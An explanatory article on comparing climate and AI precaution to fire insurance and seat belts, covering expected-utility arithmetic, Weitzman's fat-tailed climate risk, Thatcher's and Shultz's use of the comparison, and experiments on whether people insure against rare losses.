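# Insurance and seat-belt comparisons in communication about climate and AI catastrophe

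## What does it mean to call precaution a form of insurance?

Advocates of action on climate change and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often compare precaution to insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance although they do not expect a fire, and nobody calls them alarmist for it. By the same reasoning, a society can pay to guard against a catastrophe it considers unlikely, without its members having to agree that the catastrophe is coming. Advocates also compare precaution to wearing a seat belt, which drivers do on every trip while expecting to arrive safely and without giving up driving.

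The climate comparison sometimes includes odds. The Center for Progressive Reform's *On Buying Insurance, and Ignoring Cost-Benefit Analysis* notes that a homeowner has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through next year without a fire and probably has fire insurance anyway, and that young parents with similarly good odds of surviving the year often buy life insurance. It concludes that policy on extreme, uncertain risks should follow the credible worst case rather than the most likely outcome. The journalist Jeff Spross made a more tactical use of the comparison in The Week's *Do climate skeptics believe in insurance?*, advising progressives to stop asking opponents whether they believe in science and ask about insurance instead. He argued that science can describe a risk but cannot tell anyone how to react to it, while a question about insurance directly addresses how to react.

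The Effective Altruism Forum post *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* makes the same kind of argument about AI without using the word "insurance". It estimates a 2.76% chance that AI destroys humanity within 15 years, which is low by the standards of people who work on AI safety, and argues that even a reader who thinks the chance is one in a thousand should want to pay for protection.

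### Why anyone pays more than the expected loss

The forum post supports that claim with a multiplication. Its author values human survival at $1 quadrillion or more, takes 0.1% of that, and arrives at $1 trillion as a reasonable sum to spend. The product of a loss and its probability is the expected loss. (The sum works only if the trillion dollars removes the whole 0.1%. Spending that halved the risk would be worth half as much.)

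Expected loss alone does not explain why people buy insurance, though. A premium is what someone gives up for certain in exchange for protection, whether money or other benefits. Insurance companies must charge more than the expected loss to cover their own costs, so the average customer pays in more than they get back. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) traces the standard account of such choices to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should weigh outcomes by their utility, or subjective value. For each option, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. Bernoulli used the logarithm of wealth to measure utility. On that scale, halving someone's wealth reduces their utility by the same amount however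 much they start with, so a given sum of money matters far more to someone who has little left.

Take a household with wealth of 100 that faces a 1% chance of losing 90. Its expected loss is 0.9. If it stays uninsured, its expected utility is 0.99 × ln 100 + 0.01 × ln 10. If it buys full cover at a premium π, it ends up with 100 − π whatever happens. The most it would pay is the π at which the two are equal:

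ln(100 − π) = 0.99 × ln 100 + 0.01 × ln 10

This gives π ≈ 2.28, about two and a half times the expected loss. Risk aversion is the willingness to pay more than the expected loss to get rid of a risk.

If the possible loss is 99 instead of 90, the expected loss rises only from 0.9 to 0.99, but the most the household would pay roughly doubles, to about 4.50. For a possible loss of 9, it would pay at most 0.094 against an expected loss of 0.09. Risk aversion adds little to what the household would pay when the possible loss is small, but a great deal when the loss would come close to ruin. The comparison with insurance rests on this effect, which an advocate leaves out by only multiplying a large loss by a small probability.

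The exact figures depend on the logarithm. A risk-neutral household, with no risk aversion, would pay at most 0.9 or 0.99. The World Economic Forum's *Would we benefit from climate insurance?* (2015) pointed out that the US government assumed risk neutrality when it estimated the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The estimate therefore left out any wish to insure against the worst outcomes. One possible explanation, according to the article, is that people may confuse a regulation whose effects are uncertain with one that reduces an existing uncertainty, when only the latter resembles an insurance policy.

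At the other extreme, logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth nears zero. As the possible loss approaches the full 100, the most the household would pay for insurance therefore rises towards everything it owns. Models of extinction can produce similar results. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under existential risk from AI, a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even in the mildest case calculated. With a higher value of the same preference parameter, the planner would either prefer not to build the technology at all or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk.

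These numbers are upper limits on what a buyer would pay, not actual prices. Homeowners readily accept fire insurance because the premium is small compared with the value of the house. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that cutting emissions or delaying an AI system will be similarly cheap, so an advocate who uses the comparison still has to show what the precaution costs. The theory also describes a consistent buyer more than a typical one. Slovic and colleagues describe laboratory subjects who tended to turn down insurance against large but unlikely losses.

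### Compensation, smaller losses and smaller odds

Fire insurance does not prevent fires. It pays money afterwards, and most of what advocates want done about climate or AI works in some other way. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew the relevant distinction in 1972, and Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, restate it for health care. Market insurance is a contract that pays compensation after a loss. Self-insurance is spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens, as when early detection makes an illness less severe. Self-protection is spending that makes the loss less likely in the first place, as diet and exercise do. Here is how the usual examples sort:

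| Measure | What it changes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fire insurance | Money arrives after the fire | Market insurance |
| Seat belt | A crash does less harm | Self-insurance |
| Collision-avoidance system | A crash becomes less likely | Self-protection |
| Emissions cuts | A climate catastrophe becomes less likely | Mainly self-protection |
| Testing an AI system before release | A dangerous release becomes less likely | Self-protection |
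| Liability cover for an AI company | Money goes to claimants after the harm | Market insurance |

The two favourite comparisons, fire insurance and seat belts, both describe measures that do not change the likelihood of the event, while the policies they are used to support mostly work by reducing it. Writers who use the comparison have noticed at least part of this mismatch. The Center for Progressive Reform post concedes that the comparison is imperfect because no insurer can provide another planet while this one is repaired, and it likens emissions cuts to fireproofing a house. Spross compares emissions cuts to a motorcyclist's helmet and leather jacket.

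Whether a precaution is self-insurance or self-protection depends on what one counts as the loss. A seat belt is self-insurance if the loss is the crash, but it looks more like self-protection if the loss is a death on the road, which the belt makes less likely. The Center for Progressive Reform post calls emissions cuts self-insurance, which is defensible because lower emissions also reduce the damage from ordinary warming. Brookings' *Enhancing climate change resilience through self-protection, public investment, and market insurance* classifies a house on stilts as self-protection, although stilts don't stop the flood. The table counts the crash, the climate catastrophe and the dangerous release as the losses, and its labels hold on that reading.

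The distinction changes the arithmetic, too. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out the standard model. Someone with wealth w spends an amount e to bring the probability of a loss L down to p(e), and then has an expected utility of

p(e) × u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

The person pays e whether or not the loss occurs, and nobody compensates them if it does. Suppose the household from the earlier example can buy a measure that halves its risk, from 1% to 0.5%. It would pay up to about 1.09 with 90 at stake, but only about 0.94 with 99 at stake. The larger loss reduces the most the household would pay for the measure, whereas it nearly doubled the most it would pay for full insurance. This is because, if the measure fails, the household has to cover its cost out of the 1 it has left.

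This result is a quirk of a two-outcome model with logarithmic utility, and it would be a mistake to base climate or AI policy on it. A measure that eliminated the risk would still be worth as much as full cover, 2.28 or 4.50. The intuition that a worse disaster always justifies a bigger payment holds for full insurance, but it needs a separate argument for partial prevention.

### The comparison as a frame

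Calling a carbon tax or a testing requirement "insurance" changes the description of the policy but not the policy itself. Psychologists study such changes as framing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the options, the outcomes and the probabilities linking them, as the person choosing sees them. In the best-known demonstration, which Slovic and colleagues recount, students read about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. In one version, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other version offered the same two programmes but described the certain one as leaving 400 people to die, and 78% preferred the gamble.

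An insurance frame presents a policy's cost as a modest payment made now against an uncertain and severe loss. A seat-belt frame presents a safety measure as a routine precaution taken while the activity continues. Both can change more than the wording, unlike the disease problem, which described the same facts in different words. Someone who hears that AI testing is like fire insurance may infer that testing costs little, that somebody has calculated the odds, or that the protection is complete.

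The word "insurance" might make partial prevention more appealing by suggesting full cover against something. Slovic and colleagues asked students about a vaccine that would cut their risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. When told that the vaccine protected half of the people who took it, 40% said they would get vaccinated. When told that it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57% said they would. The experiment did not test the word "insurance", so it is a guess that the word has the same effect.

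### Other things that "insurance" means in these debates

The comparison is easy to confuse with talk about actual insurance. A politician who blames climate change for rising home-insurance bills is describing an expense families already have, whereas the insurance frame is an argument for accepting a burden now to guard against a loss that may never happen. A poll showing that voters resent their premiums is therefore no evidence about the frame, and that resentment might even make the frame less persuasive.

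In AI policy, insurance in the literal sense means liability cover for companies that build or use AI. Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposed four policy interventions to build up an American market for AI liability cover. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argued for catastrophe bonds, which move a defined disaster risk from an insured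 party to investors, on the ground that traditional insurance cannot handle the most extreme risks.

A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI uses fire insurance as a precedent in discussing whether insurers could in effect regulate AI companies. Sceptics worry about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The author replies that insurers can still reduce harm where the incentives to take care were too weak to begin with. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but has little reason to count that benefit. Ehrlich and Yin make a related point about health insurance, where self-protection can either replace insurance or accompany it, depending largely on whether the insurer monitors people's precautions and rewards them with lower premiums. These sources concern who pays and who takes care under real contracts, so they don't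 show how a voter responds on hearing that AI safety is like insuring a house.

### The two questions

Comparing precaution to insurance may make it feel ordinary instead of alarmist. Warnings about climate or AI catastrophe easily turn into fear appeals, which try to persuade by describing a threat and its harm. They can also provoke reactance, the resistance that arises when a message feels like pressure. Likening precaution to a familiar household purchase is meant to let people take a severe risk seriously without frightening them or making them feel pressured.

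The other question is whether the comparison changes support for policy. Readers' opinion of a message could easily differ from its effect on their policy views. A reader may find the insurance frame calm and sensible but still oppose a carbon tax because the tax seems too high or because they think someone else should pay it. Another reader may support strict AI testing after a frightening message, even if they call the message alarmist.

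Answering either question directly requires a message test, which compares how people respond to different wordings or arguments, ideally after assigning them at random. The most informative test would give two groups the same case for a policy, but include the insurance comparison for only one. Studies of who buys flood insurance, or of which slogans get drivers to buckle up, provide only indirect evidence. They can show whether people treat real premiums and seat belts as the comparison assumes, but not how people respond when an advocate uses the same language about climate or AI.

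## How did climate policy come to be described as insurance?

The insurance comparison entered climate policy through politics and economics at about the same time. Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, used it at an international conference in 1990 to defend early action. In the early 1990s, economists used it to work out how much to spend before anyone knew how bad warming would be.

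### Hedging before the science is settled

In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) used a computer model called Global 2100 to estimate what limits on carbon dioxide emissions would cost each region of the world. They used "insurance" to mean a combination of emissions cuts, technology development and research to resolve the scientific uncertainty, and they looked for the cheapest combination.

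In Manne and Richels's model, a planner has to act before knowing how much action is necessary, and can adjust later. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, calls them pioneers in bringing such sequential decisions into climate models. He reports that they gave probabilities of 16% and 24% to two possible targets for cutting emissions below the 1990 level, and 60% to the possibility that no limit would be necessary.

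An example with invented costs shows why anyone would prepare for a limit that probably won't come. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a limit will be needed. Meeting it would cost 5 without preparation, while preparing costs 1 now and reduces the later cost to 2. The expected cost is 0.4 × 5 = 2 without preparation and 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 with it. Preparing is slightly cheaper on average, although there is a 60% chance that the money spent on it will be wasted. A planner who could learn today whether the limit will be needed would prepare only if it will, at an expected cost of 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 1.2. Research that gave the answer in time would therefore be worth up to 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which is why it belongs in the package.

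Unlike the homeowner who buys fire insurance, this planner has no risk aversion and hedges only because late, hurried cuts cost more.

Waiting can have value too. Ha-Duong recalls the textbook case of a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Neither the valley nor the money spent on the dam could be recovered, so both are reasons to wait for better information. With climate change the two considerations conflict, because waiting lets carbon dioxide accumulate, while cutting emissions early may mean scrapping power plants that could safely have kept running.

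Economists who modelled this trade-off reached different results, so the insurance idea alone doesn't settle how much to do now. In Ha-Duong's survey, including uncertainty justified about 50% more emissions control in one model, the prospect of learning more justified smaller cuts now in others, and another model showed little difference. His own model mostly supported early action, and the flexibility that early cuts preserved was worth about half their apparent extra cost.

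### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman turned from a few scenarios with assigned odds to disasters whose odds nobody can determine precisely. He assumed that gradual policies would leave roughly a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". He based them on 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and added an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils.

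The far end of a probability distribution is its tail. In a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, probability falls away extremely fast as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail it shrinks slowly. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves that agree about moderate warming. Both give a 50% chance that climate sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C. Beyond that they separate:

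| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C or more | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C or more | 1.4% | About 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C or more | 0.8% | About 1 in 3 billion |

On the fat-tailed curve, each doubling of the temperature divides the probability by about eight, from 50% at 3°C to 6% at 6°C and 0.8% at 12°C. If damage grows less than eightfold with each doubling, the extreme outcomes add less and less to the expected loss. If it grows faster than that, each doubling adds more than the one before, and the expected loss grows without limit unless something caps the damage. On the thin-tailed curve, going from 6°C to 12°C divides the probability by nearly 70 million, so damage would have to increase by the same factor for the hotter outcome to add as much to the expected loss.

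Weitzman expects a fat tail because nobody has enough experience of extreme warming to know the right probability curve. If an analyst trusts the thin-tailed curve but allows a 10% chance that its spread should be twice as wide, the probability of at least 10°C of warming rises roughly a thousandfold, from less than one in a million to about 1 in 1,300.

A fat tail has little effect on a model's results if the model assumes that extreme warming does little damage. Weitzman complained that a standard formula put the damage from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that damage would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. (He acknowledged that the formula's author had never meant it for such temperatures.) He contrasted the 19% figure with research suggesting that 11–12°C of warming would expose more than half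 of today's population to periods of lethal heat.

In one of Weitzman's examples, a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe would justify giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid it. The figure can be reproduced with a utility function of −1/c, where c is consumption. Set present consumption at 1 and treat the catastrophe as a fall to one thousandth of that. Expected utility without protection is then

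−(0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 1,000) ≈ −6

which is the utility of living on one sixth of present consumption for certain. But if the catastrophe leaves one hundredth of consumption instead of one thousandth, the most that society would pay falls from 83% to 33%. Nobody knows which number is right, and the answer depends heavily on it.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is an extreme version of this reasoning. Under his assumptions, the amount worth paying to avoid a fat-tailed disaster rises towards everything society produces. Critics objected that the theorem's infinite expected loss makes no sense. Weitzman agreed that society wouldn't pay 100% of output, but replied that capping the loss only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the cap.

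With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, his thin-tailed curve gives a 29% chance of at least 5°C of warming, while his fat-tailed curve gives 25%. If losses were capped at their 5°C level, the thin-tailed curve could therefore justify more precaution than the fat-tailed one. A fat tail strengthens the case for insurance only if warming beyond 5°C would be much worse.

For Weitzman, the premium was the cost of keeping greenhouse gas concentrations down. On the fat-tailed curve, stabilising them at 500 parts per million instead of 800 reduces the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 4.8% to 0.83%. This is self-protection, which leaves some of the risk in place. As a rough benchmark for the premium, Weitzman suggested the 3% of national income that the United States already spent on a clean environment. He also proposed comparing the cost with what homeowners pay for fire insurance,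 but admitted that his theory did not easily determine how much catastrophe insurance to buy. He later wrote a book on the subject for general readers, *Climate Shock* (2015), with the economist Gernot Wagner.

### Thatcher's premium and Shultz's policy

Thatcher proposed much more modest measures. In *Speech at the Second World Climate Conference*, Thatcher (1990) described precautionary policies as "a sort of premium on insurance against fire, flood or other disaster", according to the text her office released. These policies included energy efficiency, cleaner fuels and replanting forests. Britain would also return its carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their part.

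Citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific advisory body, she said that on present trends the earth would warm faster than at any time since the last ice age, and warned of rising seas and advancing deserts. She did not call the loss unlikely, but she said it was uncertain how much humans had contributed so far and how much warming would follow. The warming might be smaller than predicted, or it might arrive sooner.

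Thatcher also promised that the premium would "pay dividends" even if the gloomier predictions proved wrong, through cleaner air, less acid rain and lower energy costs. Fire insurance, by contrast, pays nothing if the house doesn't burn. Measures that save money are worth taking even without the insurance argument, so her examples left open the harder question of how much to pay for protection alone. She did set a limit, calling it absurd to adopt policies that would bankrupt industrial nations or condemn poorer ones to worsening poverty.

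George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, was the comparison's best-known political advocate in the United States. He took as his precedent the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Roll Call's *On environment, Shultz diverged from current GOP* (2021) reports that he pitched the treaty to Reagan as an "insurance policy". The Environmental Law Institute's *George P. Shultz* gives the same account and adds that the feared harm was widespread skin cancer and other damage to health.

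Records from 1987 confirm that Shultz mattered, but other arguments are more prominent in them. In the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), Shultz warns a cabinet colleague that "backsliding" could reopen the whole negotiation. His department also feared that if the talks failed, American courts would force the country to cut the chemicals on its own. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs.

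That estimate makes the treaty an odd precedent for insurance. Insurance normally costs more than the expected loss, but the council estimated that the treaty would cost about one hundredth of the expected harm it would prevent. Even a government with no risk aversion would have signed. Shultz may still have used the phrase in private. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't yet have the answers, and within a week he had approved every position Shultz's department supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between something of a mystery.

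Shultz applied the lesson to climate change in a March 2015 opinion article. Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* quotes him: "So why don't we follow Reagan's example and take out an insurance policy?" As insurance, he proposed sustained funding for energy research and a revenue-neutral carbon tax, meaning that the government would not keep the money. SEJ's *Former Reagan Official Predicts GOP Skeptics Will Be 'Mummed' By Climate Change* adds that the tax would start small and rise slowly. Shultz did not estimate how likely climate damage was. He acknowledged that some people had doubts, but argued that if they were wrong, the consequences would be mostly bad and in some cases catastrophic.

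### The appeal to conservatives

Shultz addressed his own party, and others also used the argument to persuade conservatives. Physics Today's *Washington Post affirms a proposed Reagan way on climate* describes a newspaper editorial, published alongside his article, that explicitly recommended the approach to conservatives. Thatcher's speech was later used in a similar way, as the title of SEJ's *How Margaret Thatcher Made the Conservative Case for Climate Action* suggests. The precedent did not persuade every conservative. Power Line's *Taking the Wrong Lessons from the Gipper on Climate* praised Shultz's Cold War record but rejected his claim that Reagan would have accepted a carbon tax as insurance.

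Jeff Spross, who advised asking sceptics about insurance, gave the fullest explanation of why the comparison might work. He argued in The Week that most supporters of climate policy don't understand the science better than their opponents, so when they say they believe in it they are making "a tribal statement" about which institutions they trust. A sceptic can avoid the question of trust by accepting the science and objecting that rapid changes to the energy system would be irresponsible. The insurance comparison answers that objection because responsible people buy insurance.

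Spross's figures fit the slogan less well. He defined insurance as paying "a little now", but he put the cost of climate action at about 4.8% of world output by 2100, against a loss of up to 5% in the IPCC's models. He answered that other models projected losses of between a fifth and two-thirds, and that output is a poor measure of suffering because a slight tax increase and the death of 1% of the population could each reduce it by similar amounts. He also cited a 1-in-20 chance, which he compared to the lifetime odds of colon cancer, that farm production in the American Midwest and South would fall by 70% this century.

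He then said that the wealthy should pay the premium, and suggested that sceptics might want to avoid this more than anything. A conservative who had followed his argument that far would have found a familiar partisan dispute in the last paragraph.

Spross reported no test of his advice. Freestone (2018), in *To get conservative climate contrarians to really listen, try speaking their language*, proposed a similar appeal without the word "insurance", presenting continued emissions as a "foolhardy all-in bet" that a risk-averse conservative should refuse. Freestone openly treated the choice of message as strategy, insisted that it need not distort the science, and said campaigners should test whether such messages work.

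### From an unlikely loss to a visible one

The comparison is at its simplest when the speaker concedes that the disaster will probably not happen. Its main users differed on that point:

| User | Premium | Feared loss | Did they call it unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, forests | Rapid warming, rising seas, spreading deserts | No, but its extent was uncertain |
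| Manne and Richels | Emissions cuts, technology, research | Climate damage serious enough to require limits | They gave 60% odds that no limit would be needed |
| Weitzman | Lower greenhouse gas concentrations | Warming of 10°C or more | Yes, with odds of about 5% |
| Shultz | Energy research and a carbon tax | Consequences that could be catastrophic | No |
| Spross | Clean energy and efficiency | Ruined farmland, flooded property | He gave 1-in-20 odds for the worst losses |

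Thatcher treated warming as the expected course of events in 1990, while almost two decades later Weitzman stressed that the worst case was improbable, so the argument did not move steadily from remote danger to present harm. Weitzman wrote that a climate disaster seemed "only" very unlikely, whereas disasters from asteroids or biotechnology seemed extremely unlikely.

Shultz's remarks show the change most clearly. He often pointed to melting Arctic sea ice, and DeSmog's *George Shultz, Reagan's Secretary Of State, On Climate Change* traces his concern to time-lapse footage of the ice disappearing. The Journal's *An unlikely, conservative climate hero* quotes him calling climate change "a matter of observation" and then immediately recommending an insurance policy.

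Climate policy can still be described as insurance when climate harm is already visible, but only if it covers worse losses still to come, since nobody can insure against a loss that has already happened. The insurance comparison was supposed to let sceptics support the policy while admitting only that the scientists might be right. Sceptics who are told that the harm is already visible have to accept that the scientists are right.

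Official climate assessments kept the reasoning behind the insurance comparison but called it risk management. By 2022 nearly all the major assessments were organised around it, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Risks and Costs of Climate Change*. The US National Academies, whose definition of risk management it cites, call for emissions cuts, research and new technology, much as Manne and Richels had. The Academies also call for preparations to adapt, which are self-insurance against the warming that emissions cuts do not prevent.

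## Do people want insurance against unlikely disasters?

The insurance comparison is based on the assumption that people protect themselves against unlikely disasters and think it sensible to do so. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, using laboratory games and surveys of homeowners at risk of floods and earthquakes. Many of the people they studied turned down cheap protection against the worst losses.

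### The farm game

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, ran the experiments that started the argument. In one, participants spent five hours managing a simulated farm on a computer. Each year, they chose crops and fertilisers and decided which natural hazards to insure against. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report that earnings in the game determined participants' pay. Careless choices therefore cost them money, though far less than they would on a real farm.

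There were five hazards, and every policy cost $500. The researchers matched each probability to a loss so that the expected loss was always $495. The largest loss would have cost the player the farm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, give the results, which appear here beside a theoretical benchmark:

| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Most a risk-averse farmer would pay | Participants who insured |
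|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | $1,044 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | $540 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | $503 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | $499 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | $496 | 73% |

The benchmark, which was not part of the experiment, assumes a farmer with $300,000 (an invented figure) and the logarithmic utility described earlier, and it considers one hazard at a time. That farmer would pay twice the asking price to insure against ruin, but would turn down the policies against the two most likely losses because each costs slightly more than it is worth. The participants did nearly the opposite. Two thirds did not insure against losing the farm, while almost three quarters paid $500 to avoid a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980.

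Slovic and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people can worry about only so many things. They ignore falling elevators, bursting dams and exploding televisions to get on with their lives, and a hazard with odds of 1 in 500 is easy to ignore too. The other is that people treat insurance as an investment and want something back for their money. Both policies return 99 cents on the dollar on average, but over ten years a player had a 94% chance of making at least one claim on insurance against the 25% hazard, compared with 2% on insurance against losing the farm.

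The 1977 paper also discusses more formal explanations. One is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. Another is that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing $247,500 seems much less than 125 times as bad as losing $1,980. This second explanation can't fully explain the results, because someone who felt that way and took the probabilities at face value would refuse every policy that cost more than the expected loss it covered, and most participants bought at least the policy against the most likely hazard.

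The view of insurance as an investment is a particular problem for the insurance frame, because communicators who use it are asking people to approve a payment that will probably bring nothing back. Kunreuther and Slovic write that people see insurance against a hazard that never occurs as a waste of money. Thatcher's promise that precaution would "pay dividends" whether or not the disaster happened may suit such an audience better than the word "insurance" alone.

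### Cheap flood insurance with few buyers

Real homeowners have behaved much like the players. The US government subsidised flood insurance, but Slovic and colleagues report that even 90% subsidies did not increase sales. At that discount, even a homeowner with no risk aversion should have wanted a policy, because it would cost less than the expected loss unless the full price was more than ten times that loss.

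The economist Howard Kunreuther and his collaborators interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. About half had the relevant insurance, so the researchers could compare insured and uninsured homeowners. Many knew nothing about the available insurance or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it would do. Even homeowners with firm views about the likely losses and the premium often made decisions that did not fit expected utility theory.

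Most people interviewed expected no federal aid at all after a disaster, which contradicts the explanation an economist might offer, that homeowners skip insurance because they expect the government to rescue them. Slovic and colleagues add that most appeared not to have considered how they would recover.

It can be reasonable to stay uninformed about a rare risk. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, suggest that people may neglect rare losses because learning the odds and comparing policies takes effort. If a household would need several evenings to discover that a policy is worth $40 a year more to them than it costs, they might sensibly not bother. On this account, poor sales do not show that people considered the insurance and disliked it, because many never considered it. A campaigner who supplies the facts saves readers some of this effort, but they still have to decide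 that the subject deserves their attention.

The insurance people choose voluntarily also fits the results of the farm game. Slovic and colleagues point to the popularity of policies with low deductibles, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves. People who choose these policies pay extra to cover small, fairly likely losses, which most households could absorb without help.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) discusses one proposed remedy, which is to quote the chance of a loss over many years instead of one. By 1985 the government's flood programme relied partly on compulsion, requiring insurance from anyone who wanted federal funds to build in a flood-prone area.

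### How fire insurance became normal

George Bernstein, then the Federal Insurance Administrator, told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that "people do not buy insurance voluntarily unless there is pressure on them," in testimony that Slovic and colleagues quote. Fire insurance was common, but he said most property owners bought it only after banks and other lenders united in requiring it from people with mortgages. He thought many thousands of drivers would also go without car insurance if the law didn't require it.

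Bernstein was speaking about a bill to extend flood insurance, and the quoted passage is an official's judgement without figures. But if he was right, the homeowner in the Center for Progressive Reform's example may be insured simply because they have a mortgage.

This history counts against the claim that people naturally want insurance against rare disasters. Advocates need only the weaker claim that people who have such insurance consider it sensible, however they came to have it. Generations of compulsory cover may have produced that attitude, and neither the farm game nor the flood survey was designed to measure it. Carbon taxes and AI testing rules would also be compulsory, which makes fire insurance a closer precedent than advocates usually notice, though it is a precedent for requiring precautions rather than expecting people to take them voluntarily.

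### A result that others could not pin down

Other researchers doubted the 1977 findings from early on. Much of the doubt concerned a simpler experiment from the same series, in which Slovic's team described imaginary urns that each held 1,000 red and blue balls. Participants who drew a blue ball lost points unless they had bought insurance for one point. One urn had a single blue ball, which carried a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls, which each carried a loss of 4 points. Participants again preferred to insure against the more likely, smaller losses.

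The urn game is an odd model of disaster insurance because losing points can't ruin anyone. The researchers asked participants to finish with as few negative points as possible, and anyone who declined insurance on the urn with one blue ball would end up one point better off in 999 draws out of 1,000.

Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure* reviews the attempts to repeat the result. Hershey and Schoemaker's *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses* (1980) used similar problems with money instead of points and found the opposite preference. In 1994, Loubergé and Outreville varied the questionnaire's layout. When they presented the problems one at a time and in mixed order, participants mostly preferred to insure against rare, large losses. When the researchers grouped the problems in order of probability, between 40% and 60% of participants insured against each loss, with no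 clear tendency in either direction.

Theil then ran his own version with 118 students in Vienna and published the results in 2000. He stated losses in money and described probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand, as insurers often do. When the premium equalled the expected loss, 60% of the students insured against a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000, but only 28% insured against a 25% chance of losing 400. The pattern was much the same when he made the premium higher or lower. Theil concluded that the earlier experiment had found a preference for insuring small, likely losses only because of how it presented them.

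His explanation suits the urn game better than the farm game, which stated losses in dollars and paid people according to their results. In the supporting analysis, Theil pooled 491 people from four groups in three studies and found that their choices varied with the format of the losses and probabilities. But the participants weren't randomly assigned to the formats, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

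A much larger experiment later found the original pattern again. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) recruited 1,730 people, who each earned $5 by typing out two passages of text and then risked losing some of the money. They chose how much of the possible loss to insure, from none to all, in 12 situations with different probabilities of loss and insurance prices. They bought more cover when the loss was more likely. The researchers had also measured each person's attitude to risk and used the results in 17 theoretical models. All the models predicted at least as much cover for rarer losses as for likelier ones, and all did worse than random guesses at predicting how much people would buy.

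The participants also responded to price less than a sixth as strongly as a simple expected-utility model predicted. That fits the failure of the flood subsidies, and it may discourage advocates who hope to persuade people by showing that the premium is small. Still, losing part of $5 is very different from losing a farm, so the experiment by Jaspersen and colleagues is better evidence against Theil's diagnosis than it is of how people respond to catastrophes.

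These results are too mixed to show either that people generally refuse to insure against rare disasters or that they are naturally inclined to do so. Even among Theil's students, four in ten declined a fairly priced policy against the largest loss.

### Paying nothing or paying a great deal

Some people will pay far more than the expected loss to avoid a rare risk, which percentages of buyers don't show. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some participants bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

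In a second experiment, McClelland and colleagues kept the probability at 1% and raised the loss to $40. They found a similar division, which persisted over 50 rounds. Participants may not have learned much from experience, because a loss with a 1% chance of happening in each round has about a 60% chance of not happening at all in 50 rounds. Homeowners on a flood plain can likewise go decades without learning whether their decision about insurance was sound.

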